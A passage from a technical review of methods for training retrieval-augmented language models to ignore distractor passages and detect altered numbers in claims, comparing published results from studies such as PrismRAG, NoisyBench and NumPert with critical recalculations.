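| Distractors only | 62.4% | 23.2% | 12.3% | 36.1 |
| Both | 62.1% | 22.9% | 15.1% | 39.2 |

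It is unclear whether distractors or reasoning helped more, because some entries in the table have probably been swapped. According to the last column, distractors alone added 1.9 points and reasoning alone added 2.8, so distractors account for about two fifths of the 5.0-point gain on CRAG. But in the reasoning-only row, 59.3 minus 23.2 is 36.1, which is the score reported for distractors only, and in the distractors-only row the same subtraction gives 39.2. Even as reported, the two gains differ by only about six questions.

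The reasoning items also contained between four and nine passages on average, and each question came from only one of them. "Reasoning only" training therefore also gave the model practice at ignoring irrelevant text. The ablation was run only on CRAG, so it doesn't show how much of the 5.4-point average gain came from each of the two parts.

PrismRAG also made the model decline to answer more often. On short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, with no passages supplied, correct answers fell from 20% to 14% and wrong answers from 36% to 22%, which raised the factuality score from about −16 to −8.

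### Invented passages and relevance scores

*Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) built 1,653 examples that each contain one true passage and one that GPT-4o invented. The target answer uses only the true passage. After 20 steps of fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the held-out tenth of the data rose from 76.97% to 98.18% (127 to 162 of 165 questions). Marking the boundaries between passages with tags made little difference, and the final accuracy was 96.97%.

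GPT-4o marked an answer as accurate if it added nothing to the true passage, even if it answered only part of the question. Separate ratings for helpfulness and depth were also high, so the answers were probably not just evasive.

It is less clear how the model recognised the true passage. Some invented passages contain clues, such as an old date or a company with a similar name. But GPT-4o wrote all the invented passages in both the training and test data, so the model may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Lee, Lin and Tan acknowledge that the invented passages may differ from real retrieval errors. A test with false passages written by people would show how much of the gain depends on such differences.

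*OpenDecoder* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) feeds each passage's relevance score from the search system into the model's attention. It divides each score by the highest one, so the top-scoring passage gets a weight of 1, and it trains the model on passages of mixed relevance. The weights would help least against hard distractors. If the search system gives the Aldery passage 0.80, the Westmark passage 0.76 and a passage about cheese 0.20, the weights are 1, 0.95 and 0.25, so the Westmark passage keeps almost all of its influence while the cheese passage loses most of it.

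### Whether elaborate recipes are still needed

Ding and colleagues compared recipes on older and newer models to find out whether better models still need them. Most recipes train the model on bare answers with one passage per question, and differ only in how they choose the passage. The other two, RAAT and IRM, change the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

RAAT trains on the hardest of several sets of passages and penalises the gap between the hardest and the easiest. If $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the losses on those two, it minimises $L_{\max} + w(L_{\max}-L_{\min})^2$, where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. IRM adds up the losses $R_1,\dots,R_m$ under different retrieval conditions and penalises their variance:

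$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

The table gives exact match (the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer), averaged across four datasets. At test time, each model read the top five search results.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 34.78 | 29.98 | 32.96 |
| Gold passage, dropping questions without one | 35.62 | 41.36 | 36.23 | 38.36 |
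| Gold passage, or top result if none | 39.34 | 46.01 | 38.68 | 40.75 |
| Top search result | 41.66 | 49.15 | 39.33 | 41.16 |
| RetRobust | 40.74 | 47.82 | 40.04 | 41.30 |
| Random search result | 41.07 | 48.30 | 39.40 | 40.72 |
| Passage from another question | 39.82 | 45.87 | 38.27 | 39.72 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 | – | – |
| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 | 37.73 | 40.56 |

Llama-3-8B averaged 48.30 when trained on passages chosen at random from the top 20 search results for each question, less than a point below the best recipe, which used the top result. Both beat training on gold passages, probably because the test passages were also ordinary, imperfect search results. A passage from the top 20 is usually on topic and may contain the answer, so the result doesn't show that any text would work as well. Training on passages from other questions averaged 45.87.

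The gap between the best and worst recipes shrank from 11.1 points on Llama-2 to 7.8 on Llama-3, and from 3.8 to 2.9 between the two Qwen models. In the Llama models, IRM accounts for most of the change. It beat every other recipe by at least five points on Llama-2 but fell behind several simpler ones on Llama-3. The five recipes that keep every question and differ only in their choice of passage differed by at most 2.3 points on Llama-2 and 3.3 on Llama-3. These small differences are uncertain because a quarter of the average comes from WebQuestions, which has only 278 test questions.

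The pattern is no clearer in larger models. On Natural Questions, random results were one point better than gold passages for Qwen2.5-72B and one point worse for Llama-3-70B. For the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, gold passages were three points better.

Ding and colleagues suggest that newer models need less help because their confidence better reflects whether their answers are correct. On HotpotQA, untuned Llama-2 was more confident in its wrong answers (95.8%) than in its right ones (93.8%), while untuned Llama-3 was more confident in its right answers, by 6.2 points. Fine-tuning Llama-3 on random search results widened that gap to 12.8 points, so even the newer model benefited from simple training.

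Much of the overall gain is also specific to the dataset. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions with random results raised its score on that dataset from 30.0% to 43.4%. When the training questions came from HotpotQA instead, its score on Natural Questions reached only 34.1%.

### Rewarding the model for finding the right passage

Lee, Jo and colleagues found evidence that distractors remain a problem for stronger models. Their NoisyBench adds distractors to 11 benchmarks. Three test question answering from passages, and the others test reasoning, alignment (such as avoiding social bias) and tool use. Hard distractors cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. The drop varied greatly even within question answering, from less than two points on SealQA to about 50 on MuSiQue, where the score fell from 87.3 to 37.4.

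For training, they made a dataset called NoisyInstruct. Each item combines a question and answer with a distractor, a helpful passage, both or neither. They tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a prepared answer and its supporting text, and reinforcement learning with GRPO, which Yu and colleagues also used to train their paraphraser. Their version of GRPO can add a "rationale-aware reward" for finding the useful information:

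1. The model makes several attempts at a question. In each, it copies or paraphrases the information it considers useful between two markers, and then answers.
2. A judge model checks the final answer.
3. A judge model compares the marked text with the helpful passage and gives a reward of 1 for a match or 0 otherwise.
4. Training makes attempts with above-average total reward more likely and the others less likely.

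Suppose the model makes three attempts at the Aldery question, and each reward is worth one point:

| Text the model marks | Answer | Answer reward only | Answer and source rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is 1,149 metres long" | 1,149 metres | 1 | 2 |
| The Westmark sentence | 1,149 metres | 1 | 1 |
| The Westmark sentence | 1,194 metres | 0 | 0 |

With only the answer reward, training encourages the first two attempts equally, although the second reached the right answer by luck or from memory. With both rewards, the average reward is 1, so training encourages only the first attempt. The method needs a strict judge, because otherwise a model could get the source reward by copying every passage between the markers.

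These are the scores with hard distractors, first on the three question-answering sets and then on average across all 11 benchmarks:

| Model and training | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 33.1 | 29.0 | 17.5 | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.1 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| Answer reward | 31.8 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 31.5 |
| Answer and source rewards | 36.7 | 32.0 | 20.5 | 33.4 |
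| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, none | 21.1 | 26.0 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.3 | 17.0 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Answer reward | 26.9 | 47.0 | 34.3 | 23.4 |
| Answer and source rewards | 22.8 | 45.0 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, none | 37.5 | 61.0 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.7 | 38.6 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| Answer reward | 40.5 | 63.3 | 50.3 | 42.3 |
| Answer and source rewards | 42.5 | 65.3 | 51.9 | 44.4 |

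Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average scores of both Qwen models but more than doubled the DeepSeek model's average. That increase is largely because Lee, Jo and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The DeepSeek model's score on one tool-use benchmark rose from 0.8 to 3.9, which alone would have raised its average from 6.3 to 14.7. On the question-answering sets, its score rose on SealQA but fell on the other two.

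The source reward improved the average of all three models, but it helped question answering less consistently. Compared with the answer reward alone, it added about two points on each set for Qwen3-30B, improved two of the three sets for Qwen3-4B, and lowered all three scores for the DeepSeek model.

The starting score for Qwen3-4B is also in doubt. Its average with hard distractors was 32.7 in the main benchmark results but 24.6 in the training experiment, although both are described as using the same version of the model. Measured from 32.7, the final score of 33.4 is a gain of only 0.7 points. With random documents, the reported average after training with both rewards is 55.5, but the 11 scores in that row of the table have a harmonic mean of about 44.7. Using that mean, the gain over the starting average of 35.7 would be about 25%, not the reported 55%.

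### How far the two studies disagree

Ding and colleagues found that several ways of choosing training passages work about equally well, and Lee, Jo and colleagues found that distractors lower scores substantially. Both can be true, since a model may lose many points to distractors whichever passages it is trained on. Lee, Jo and colleagues also found that robustness improved little between Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model does not fully solve the problem.

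The real disagreement is about supervised fine-tuning, which raised Llama-3-8B's average by up to 14 points in one study and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 8 in the other. Differences in the experiments could explain much of this:

- **Task.** Ding and colleagues mostly trained and tested on the same dataset, where learning the expected short answers raises exact match. NoisyInstruct is a general collection that includes mathematics, code and conversation, and the tests came from other sources.
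- **Distractors.** Their models read five passages of 100 words each. Most NoisyBench distractors exceed 12,000 tokens, while supervised fine-tuning on NoisyInstruct cut off each example at 8,192 tokens. The models therefore never practised on texts as long as most of those in the test.
- **Models and settings.** Lee, Jo and colleagues trained models that reason at length before answering, and they blame the losses on forgetting. They also used a learning rate ten times as high, which makes larger changes to the model at each step.

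PrismRAG's results suggest that the training target matters too, since training on bare answers lowered Llama-3.1-70B's average score while training on reasoned answers raised it. But when Lee, Jo and colleagues sorted several answers to each question by length, the longer ones were less accurate when hard distractors were present. A confused model may write more, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

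For a RAG system, ordinary search results are a sensible first choice of training passages, and a more elaborate recipe is worth using only if it works better on the system's own documents. The case for elaborate recipes may be even weaker for newer models than for those trained in these experiments, which all date from 2025 or earlier. The newer models in Luo and colleagues' test lost only a few points when given topical documents, but those are milder distractors than passages chosen or written to mislead.

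## Changing numbers slightly and labelling the result

Changing a number usually makes the original label wrong, unlike paraphrasing or adding a distractor. Whoever edits the number has to work out the new label, which depends on where in the example the number appears.

### Four places to change a number

| Place | Edit | Correct response | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The Aldery Bridge is 1,194 metres long", checked against the original passage | The verdict changes from true to false | Comparing a statement with evidence |
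| Gold passage | "It is 1,194 metres long" | The answer changes to 1,194 metres | Reading the number instead of recalling it |
| Distractor | The Westmark Bridge goes from 1,194 to 1,150 metres | The answer stays 1,149 metres | Matching each number to its subject |
| Candidate answer | "1,194 metres", offered as an answer to the original question | Reject it | Checking another model's answer |

Aarnes and Setty found that training a model on one kind of edit, to the claim or to the passage, did not prepare it for the other, even though the two look symmetrical.

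In the distractor, the new number is only one metre from the right answer, and the model should still ignore it. Stray numbers cause errors. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant sentences into school mathematics problems. Adding one sentence with a number, such as "He runs 60 meters each sprint", lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 94% to 84% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 97% to 96%. Sentences without numbers lowered accuracy less, but they came from a different source, so the numbers may not explain the whole difference.

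An edit to the gold passage must change every mention of the number. If a later sentence still gives the length as "1.149 kilometres", the passage contradicts itself and neither answer is clearly right. The edit can also fail without anyone noticing. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used a program to change a number in each of three retrieved passages. The program changed all three only 6% of the time, because most of the passages contained no number that it could swap. If the label changes when the passage doesn't, the model learns to answer "1,194 metres" from a passage that gives 1,149. The program should record each edit and change the label only if the edit succeeded.

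### How large the change should be

Swapping two digits of 1,149 can produce 1,194, at a relative distance of only 3.9%, but it can also produce 1,419 (23.5%) or 4,119 (258%). It is therefore better to choose the distance before picking a number. When an edit replaces a number with a range, Aarnes and Setty count the distance as zero if the original lies inside the range, and otherwise measure to the nearer end. By this rule, "between 1,170 and 1,210 metres" is 1.8% away from 1,149.

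Smaller changes are harder to judge. Aarnes and Setty's untuned Qwen3-8B gave the right verdict on 88.0% of claims when the number was changed by up to 10%, 90.1% when it was changed by 10% to 25%, and 96.7% when it was changed by more than 100%. About 70% of the altered claims in their test set were already false before the edit, so a model can reject them for reasons unrelated to the changed number. For claims that were true before the edit, the size of the change probably affects accuracy more than these figures suggest.

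To be wrong, a changed number has to fall outside the range of values that the original could represent. A source that gives 1,149 metres is precise to the metre, so 1,194 is wrong. But if the source gives "1,100 metres", rounded to the nearest hundred, the real length could be from 1,050 to 1,150, so 1,120 might be correct.

Within that limit, mixing small and large changes is safer than changing numbers by the same amount each time, and there should be as many decreases as increases. If every edit raises the number, a model can learn to reject any claim whose number is higher than the one in the evidence, and it will miss those that are too low.

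### Edits that leave the label alone, and other traps

Suppose the gold passage changes from 1,149 to 1,194 metres, and the task is to label claims about the bridge against the new passage. (The last row uses an opening date instead.)

| Trap | Claim | Label after the edit | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | "More than 1,100 metres long" | Still true | Test the inequality with the new number |
| Range | "Between 1,100 and 1,200 metres long" | Still true | Check whether the new number lies inside the range |
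| Rounding | "1.1 kilometres long, to one decimal place" | Now false, since 1,194 metres rounds to 1.2 kilometres | Round the new number to the claim's precision |
| "About" | "About 1,150 metres long" | Unclear | Set a tolerance in advance and drop borderline cases |
| Unit | "1.194 kilometres long" | Now true | Convert both numbers to the same unit |
| Written-out number | "One thousand one hundred and forty-nine metres long" | Now false | Convert words to digits before comparing |
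| Date | "Opened in the 1990s", when the passage changes from 1994 to 1997 | Still true | Compare at the claim's precision, and measure the change in years or days |

When a claim gives a number with "about", one could accept numbers within 2% of it, reject those more than 10% away, and discard everything between. These limits are arbitrary, and a doctor checking a dose would want tighter ones.

Claims that contain bounds are easy to mislabel after an edit. Aarnes and Setty illustrate a range edit by changing "over 30 million filed" to "over 10–15 million filed". Their rules treat the edit as turning a true claim into a false one, but if over 30 million filed, then over 15 million did too. Training on labels like this teaches a model to check whether two numbers are close and to ignore the word "over". One of their trained models made this kind of mistake, accepting $24.9 million as support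 for "grossed more than $25 million".

### NumPert's six kinds of edit

Aarnes and Setty took their edits from an earlier study of their own. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, altered claims from QuanTemp, a collection of real numerical claims with evidence from fact-checking sites. They used 260 true claims and 604 false ones, and checked the altered claims by hand. Here are the six edits, applied to "The Aldery Bridge is 1,149 metres long" where possible:

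| Edit | Version that stays true | Version that becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Number in words | "One thousand one hundred and forty-nine metres" | The number plus 10%: "one thousand two hundred and sixty-four metres" |
| Approximation | "About 1,100 metres" | The number times 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5, then rounded: "about 1,600 metres" |
| Range | 10% either side: "between 1,034 and 1,264 metres" | A range that excludes the original: "between 1,300 and 1,500 metres" |
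| Random replacement | – | A random number with as many digits: "4,823 metres" |
| Masking | – | "#### metres" |
| Negative number | – | Percentages only: "4%" becomes "-4%" |

The first three kinds come in both versions, so a model can't get the label right just by noticing number words or "about". The other three are always labelled "false", so a model trained on them could learn to reject any claim containing "#" without reading the evidence.

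Aarnes and Setty tested ten models, including five proprietary ones, and ran some of the ten both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows a selection of the results, all from prompts without worked examples. The "original" column gives accuracy on unaltered true claims, and the other columns give accuracy on the same kind of claim edited to be false.

| Model | Original | In words, +10% | Approximation | Range | Random | Negative | Masked |
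|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.3% | 68.5% | 87.7% | 82.5% | 91.1% | 62.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 84.4% | 58.8% | 78.2% | 80.3% | 84.5% | 43.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 86.0% | 78.2% | 89.4% | 87.6% | 87.9% | 34.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 56.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% | 78.9% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 73.2% | 88.8% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 47.1% | 19.3% |
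| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 89.2% | 33.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 82.7% | 83.6% | 95.3% | 93.1% | 96.7% | 54.9% | 25.8% |

The largest drops come from masked and negative numbers, the two edits with the most debatable labels. A claim with "####" in place of its number can't be checked, so "not enough information" would fit better than "false". Models often filled in the blank from the evidence and tended to treat the minus sign as a typo. The abstract gives 62% as the largest drop for leading proprietary models, but GPT-4o-mini lost 74 points on masked numbers.

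The 10% increase written in words is the closest of the six to a near-miss. With this change, GPT-4o-mini scored 29 points lower and Qwen3-32B without reasoning 26 points lower, while GPT-5 scored 10 points higher. A model can gain because the original claims are true and the edited ones are false, so a model that leans towards answering "false" does worse on the originals and better on the edits. The newer GPT-5.4 Pro, in Aarnes and Setty's 2026 study, rejected 86% of changed numbers written in words, about the same as GPT-5.

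When the prompt included examples of altered claims, Qwen3-32B with reasoning rejected 90% of claims whose numbers had been raised by 10%, up from 78% without the examples. However, its accuracy on unaltered true claims fell from 86% to 71%. One claim gave $330,000 where the evidence gave $300,000. The model treated this difference as minor without the examples but rejected the claim when given them.

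Edits that kept a claim true also caused errors. When a range replaced the exact number, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning accepted only 44% of the true claims. A 1,149-metre bridge is between 1,034 and 1,264 metres long, but that is an odd way to state its length, and a human fact-checker might also hesitate to accept it.

### Imitating the errors of real systems

Random numbers are not what a system usually produces when it misreads a document. Agand (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, describes VeNRA, a system that answers questions about financial records. It includes a small model that checks each answer, and Agand built 10,000 training examples for this checker, partly by damaging correct ones in ways that imitate real failures:

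- The "Numeric Neighbor Trap" replaces the right number with one from an adjacent table cell. If a figure was 45.5 in 2022 and 52.1 in 2023, the false answer for 2022 is 52.1.
- A changed input leaves the arithmetic correct but starts it from the wrong number. Revenue of $100 million minus expenses of $80 million gives a profit of $20 million. With revenue of $150 million, the profit becomes $70 million.
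- A changed year in the question leaves the evidence and the answer as they were, so a correct figure for 2021 becomes a wrong answer about 2020.
- A changed scale turns "millions" into "billions".

These numbers are close to the right one on the page, but not necessarily in value. The adjacent cell in the example differs from the correct value by 14.5%, while the change of scale multiplies the amount by a thousand without changing any digits. Calculation can also enlarge an error, as when a 50% change in revenue made the profit three and a half times as large.

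The number in an adjacent cell may also be correct. To catch these cases, Agand had GPT-4o audit the altered examples. An example passed if the error GPT-4o pointed out resembled the inserted number, or if its reasoning mentioned that number. Unclear cases went to another model and, if still unresolved, to a person. The audit could discard good examples whose errors were too subtle for GPT-4o to notice, and those may be the most useful. Agand gives no accuracy figures for the finished checker, so it isn't known whether these errors make better training data than random replacements.

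### When the edited passage contradicts the model's memory

The Aldery Bridge is invented, so a model can't already know its length. A model may know the real length of a famous bridge, and training on an edited passage then teaches it to give a false number because a document contains it. This is right for a system that must report what its documents contain, but it would make a system that should tell users the truth repeat typing errors in the collection.

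In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found that models adopted a passage's number less often the further it was from their own answer. They gave six models of the time 1,294 questions, each with a passage containing the answer. For drug doses, sports records and news, they multiplied the number in the passage by factors from 0.1 to 10, and they moved years by up to a century. When its own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o still gave the passage's answer 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time.

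One question was about the maximum daily dose of the psychiatric drug olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to the passage's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but stayed with 20 when it was 3, 12 or 300 mg. GPT-4o could therefore reject implausible doses even though its own answer was wrong.

The smallest changes in ClashEval were 20%, about five times the size of the change from 1,149 to 1,194. If the trend continues below 20%, models are more likely to believe near-misses than other wrong numbers, so training a model to follow near-misses would teach it little new. It would learn more from being trained to follow wild changes, but that could also weaken its resistance to large errors such as a dose of 300 mg.

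Later work supports the idea that a passage's plausibility affects whether models follow it. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on memory when the passage was less plausible, and that following the passage helped or hurt depending on the task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the model had to answer from memory but received a plausible passage that contradicted that memory.

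A wrong passage can also be worse than none. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five models on multiple-choice questions. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.3% without passages, 98.6% with correct ones and 27% when the passages supported a wrong answer. The paper also tested "numeric typos", which change numbers in a passage but leave its stated answer correct. A training example whose gold passage is edited this way should keep its old label.

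Training sets that reward a model only for following the passage don't address this danger, because a model trained only on them isn't taught to doubt a document. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), for example, offers 99,094 questions whose passages contain a substituted name or other entity, made to train models to follow the passage over their memory.

One solution is to choose the label according to the instruction. If the instruction is "Answer from the passage", the target for the edited example is "According to the passage, 1,194 metres". If the instruction is to give the true length, with a warning that the passage may contain errors, the target for a well-known bridge is the real figure, with a note that the passage gives a different one. Models respond to such instructions. When Fasolino told Llama-3.1-8B to answer only from the supplied passages and gave it irrelevant ones, it declined to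 answer in all 147 runs, although it got 84% right when allowed to answer from memory.

The data should also contain both the original and the edited passage for each question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) compared training on such pairs with training on passages that answered the question and passages that didn't, each drawn from a different dataset. Models trained on the mismatched data seemed to use the style of the dataset to decide whether to answer. A model could take the same shortcut if all the edited numbers came from one collection.

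It may help to vary whether the model's memory, the user or the document is wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models and found that most could not tell helpful outside information from harmful. Fine-tuning on varied combinations of the three sources made the models better at this. But according to *When Context Misleads* (2026), methods that help a model resist wrong passages often lower its accuracy with correct ones, so a model trained this way needs testing with both kinds of passage.

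## What training on changed numbers teaches a model

In the most detailed test of training on changed numbers, Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on claims whose numbers they had edited. The models judge claims against evidence and don't answer questions, so a high score shows that a model notices wrong numbers in claims, but not that it would find the right number in a passage when asked how long a bridge is. The models always received the correct evidence, so search errors don't affect the results.

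### The data and the training

The claims come from *QuanTemp* (V and Anand, 2024) and are about statistics, comparisons, intervals and dates. Aarnes and Setty removed the summaries that revealed the verdict and reduced the labels to true and false. This left 931 true and 2,434 false claims for training, and 264 true and 615 false for testing.

They then applied the six edits from NumPert. Only three of these (writing a number in words, approximating it, or replacing it with a range) have versions that keep a true claim true. The test set contains 1,029 edited claims that went from true to false and 545 that stayed true.

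Training minimises binary cross-entropy. If $y$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and $\hat y$ is the model's probability that the claim is true, the loss over a training set $\mathcal{T}$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{\mathcal{T}}\big[y\log\hat y + (1-y)\log(1-\hat y)\big].$$

Suppose a model gives "The Aldery Bridge is 1,149 metres long" a 0.95 probability of being true, for a loss of 0.05. If it ignores the number, it also gives 0.95 to the false version with 1,194 metres, for a loss of 3.0. A model that ignores the number does best on this pair by answering 0.5 both times, for a loss of 0.69 each. If the training data contain only the original, the model can ignore the number and still bring its loss almost to zero.

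Half of the training examples were originals and half were edited claims. The set had 17,258 records, so an even split would mean using each of the 3,365 originals two or three times. The model was trained for two passes over the data with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the model's fixed weights at low precision. Each result comes from a single run, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

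### Why unaltered claims teach a model to confirm

The table shows the share of correct verdicts on claims that were originally true and on edited claims that were false from the start.

| Model | True, unaltered | True, edited but still true | True, edited to be false | False, edited and still false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 86.35% | 84.92% | 62.80% | 94.83% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unaltered claims | 95.83% | 95.78% | 8.65% | 97.13% |
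| Qwen3-8B, trained on all six edits | 93.18% | 91.38% | 97.67% | 98.05% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, untuned | 78.12% | 80.28% | 73.96% | 96.03% |

After training on unaltered claims, the model rejected only 89 of the 1,029 claims that were true until a number in them was changed. It still rejected 97% of the edited claims that were false to begin with, so it hadn't just learned to answer "true" and must have been telling the two groups apart by something other than the number. One possibility is that a fact-checking article reads differently when its writer is debunking a claim, even without the summary. Changing one number in the claim doesn't remove those differences.

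The model's score of 95.78% on rewritten but still true claims may therefore not show robustness to rewording, because a model that confirms nearly any number will also confirm a correct one written in words.

Training on all six edits removed the fault but made the model slightly less accurate on true claims. It wrongly rejected seven more of the 264 unaltered true claims than the model trained on unaltered claims did, and its accuracy on edited claims that stayed true was about four points lower. It still did better than the untuned model in every column. The model trained on unaltered claims had fewer distinct examples to learn from, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 89 points.

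Aarnes and Setty also tried soft prompt tuning, which keeps the model fixed and trains only 20 vectors placed in front of the input. With all six edits in the training data, this method scored 35.8% on true claims made false, well below the untuned model. They reused their QLoRA settings, so settings chosen for soft prompt tuning might improve the result.

### How much better than GPT-5.4 Pro?

The trained 8B model beat GPT-5.4 Pro by 24 points on true claims that had been edited to make them false. The results for each kind of edit show where the difference comes from. The "four edits" column is an average of the published accuracies, weighted by the number of test claims of each kind, and excludes negative and masked numbers.

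| Model | In words | Approximation | Range | Random | Negative | Masked | Four edits | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, untuned | 86% | 93% | 93% | 90% | 39% | 17% | 90.3% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 79% | 89% | 87% | 86% | 36% | 16% | 84.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 70% | 85% | 82% | 87% | 27% | 9% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained | 77% | 87% | 79% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 84.5% | 88.4% |
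| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 78% | 88% | 81% | 94% | 98% | 97% | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 95% | 97% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 96% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.7% |

Masked and negative numbers make up a quarter of these claims but account for about four fifths of GPT-5.4 Pro's deficit. Without them, the deficit shrinks from 24 points to 7. The smallest trained model beats GPT-5.4 Pro by 14 points on all six edits combined, but trails it by 6 points without the masked and negative edits.

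Models probably fail on masked numbers more because the correct label is debatable than because they lack numerical skill. In the earlier NumPert tests, Aarnes and Setty included one labelled example of each edit in the prompt. Qwen3-32B, run without step-by-step reasoning, then rejected 68% of masked claims, up from 16%. A model can learn how to treat "#" from one example, but it can hardly learn to compare numbers that way. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rejection rate, however, rose only from 26% to 29%.

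Some of the remaining seven points may also come from learning the rules of the test. The same procedure created the training and test edits, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro received only a general instruction to check each claim against its evidence.

Accounting for unreadable replies has the opposite effect. The published accuracies exclude replies without a verdict in the required format, which made up about 3% of GPT-5.4 Pro's replies on these claims and 18% of the untuned 8B model's. If these replies count as errors and are spread evenly over the six edits, the four-edit averages fall to about 88% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 66% for the untuned 8B model. The trained models almost always gave a readable verdict.

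Model size matters mainly for edits that require a comparison. Even the 0.6B model learned to reject negative and masked numbers almost without error, but it caught only 77% of wrong numbers written in words, while the 4B model caught 95%.

### Which edits the training data need

A model trained on one kind of edit rejected at least 96% of false claims of that kind but often failed on the others. After training only on masked numbers, where "#" replaces the number, the model rejected 100% of masked claims but only 18% of claims with wrong numbers written as words. After training on every edit except masking, it rejected only 13% of masked claims. Recognising "#" and comparing quantities are apparently separate skills.

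Among single edits, random replacement has the highest average on false claims, at 80.6% across all six kinds. But a model can score well on false claims by rejecting any number that looks different from the one in the evidence. This is clearest for ranges, because the test contains 190 false ranges and 190 true ones.

| Training data | Rejects ranges that exclude the number | Accepts ranges that include it |
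|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 85% |
| All six edits | 96% | 93% |
| Ranges only | 97% | 95% |
| Numbers in words only | 96% | 34% |
| Random replacements only | 94% | 18% |
| All except ranges | 95% | 66% |

The model trained on random replacements gets 56% of these verdicts right overall, little better than chance. It rejects nearly every range, whether true or false.

When approximations were left out of the training data, the share of true approximations that the model accepted fell from 89% to 54%, because it had never learned that "about 1,100 metres" can be a correct way to give 1,149. Leaving them out did no harm on false approximations, 98% of which the model rejected, but the drop on true ones makes it misleading to call approximations redundant, as Aarnes and Setty do. Training data should therefore include true and false versions of each kind of rewriting wherever both exist.

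When the training data left out numbers written as words, the model's rejection rate for false claims containing them fell to 62%, below the untuned model's 70%. When the data left out negative numbers, the model rejected 67% of false claims containing them, compared with 27% for the untuned model, so training on the other edits had helped.

Dropping the unaltered examples from the training data gave the highest score of all, 98.74%, on true claims that had been edited to be false. Aarnes and Setty conclude that the unaltered examples, not the edited ones, shift the model towards rejecting true claims. But in the full results, the model trained without unaltered examples made 32 fewer errors on claims that were originally true, whether edited or not, and 41 more on claims that were originally false. So it accepted more claims of both kinds, and its overall accuracy did not improve.

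### Small changes and large ones

High scores on edited claims could mean the model learned to spot edited text. To test this, Aarnes and Setty grouped the edited claims by relative distance. The last column below is calculated from their accuracies.

| Relative distance | Untuned 8B | Trained on all edits | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 88.0% | 95.5% | 7.5 | 62% |
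| 10% to 25% | 90.1% | 98.6% | 8.4 | 85% |
| 25% to 50% | 94.1% | 99.4% | 5.3 | 90% |
| 50% to 100% | 94.1% | 98.8% | 4.8 | 80% |
| Over 100% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 2.9 | 88% |

The gains are largest for changes of less than 25%, which suggests that the trained model is using the size of the number. A model that only recognised edited text should improve about equally whatever the size of the change, since "one thousand two hundred metres" looks no more edited than "nine thousand metres". It might improve most on large changes, which tend to be more conspicuous.

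The argument has a weakness, though, because the untuned model made more errors on small changes, which left more room to improve. As a share of the untuned model's errors, the improvement was smallest for changes of up to 10%.

Edits that keep a claim true are better evidence of what the model learned. They contain the same number words, ranges and "about" as edits that make a claim false, so a model that only detected edits would reject both. The trained model accepted 91% of the edited claims that stayed true, so it must be taking some account of the number's value, at least for the kinds of edit that come in both versions.

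### When the number changes in the evidence

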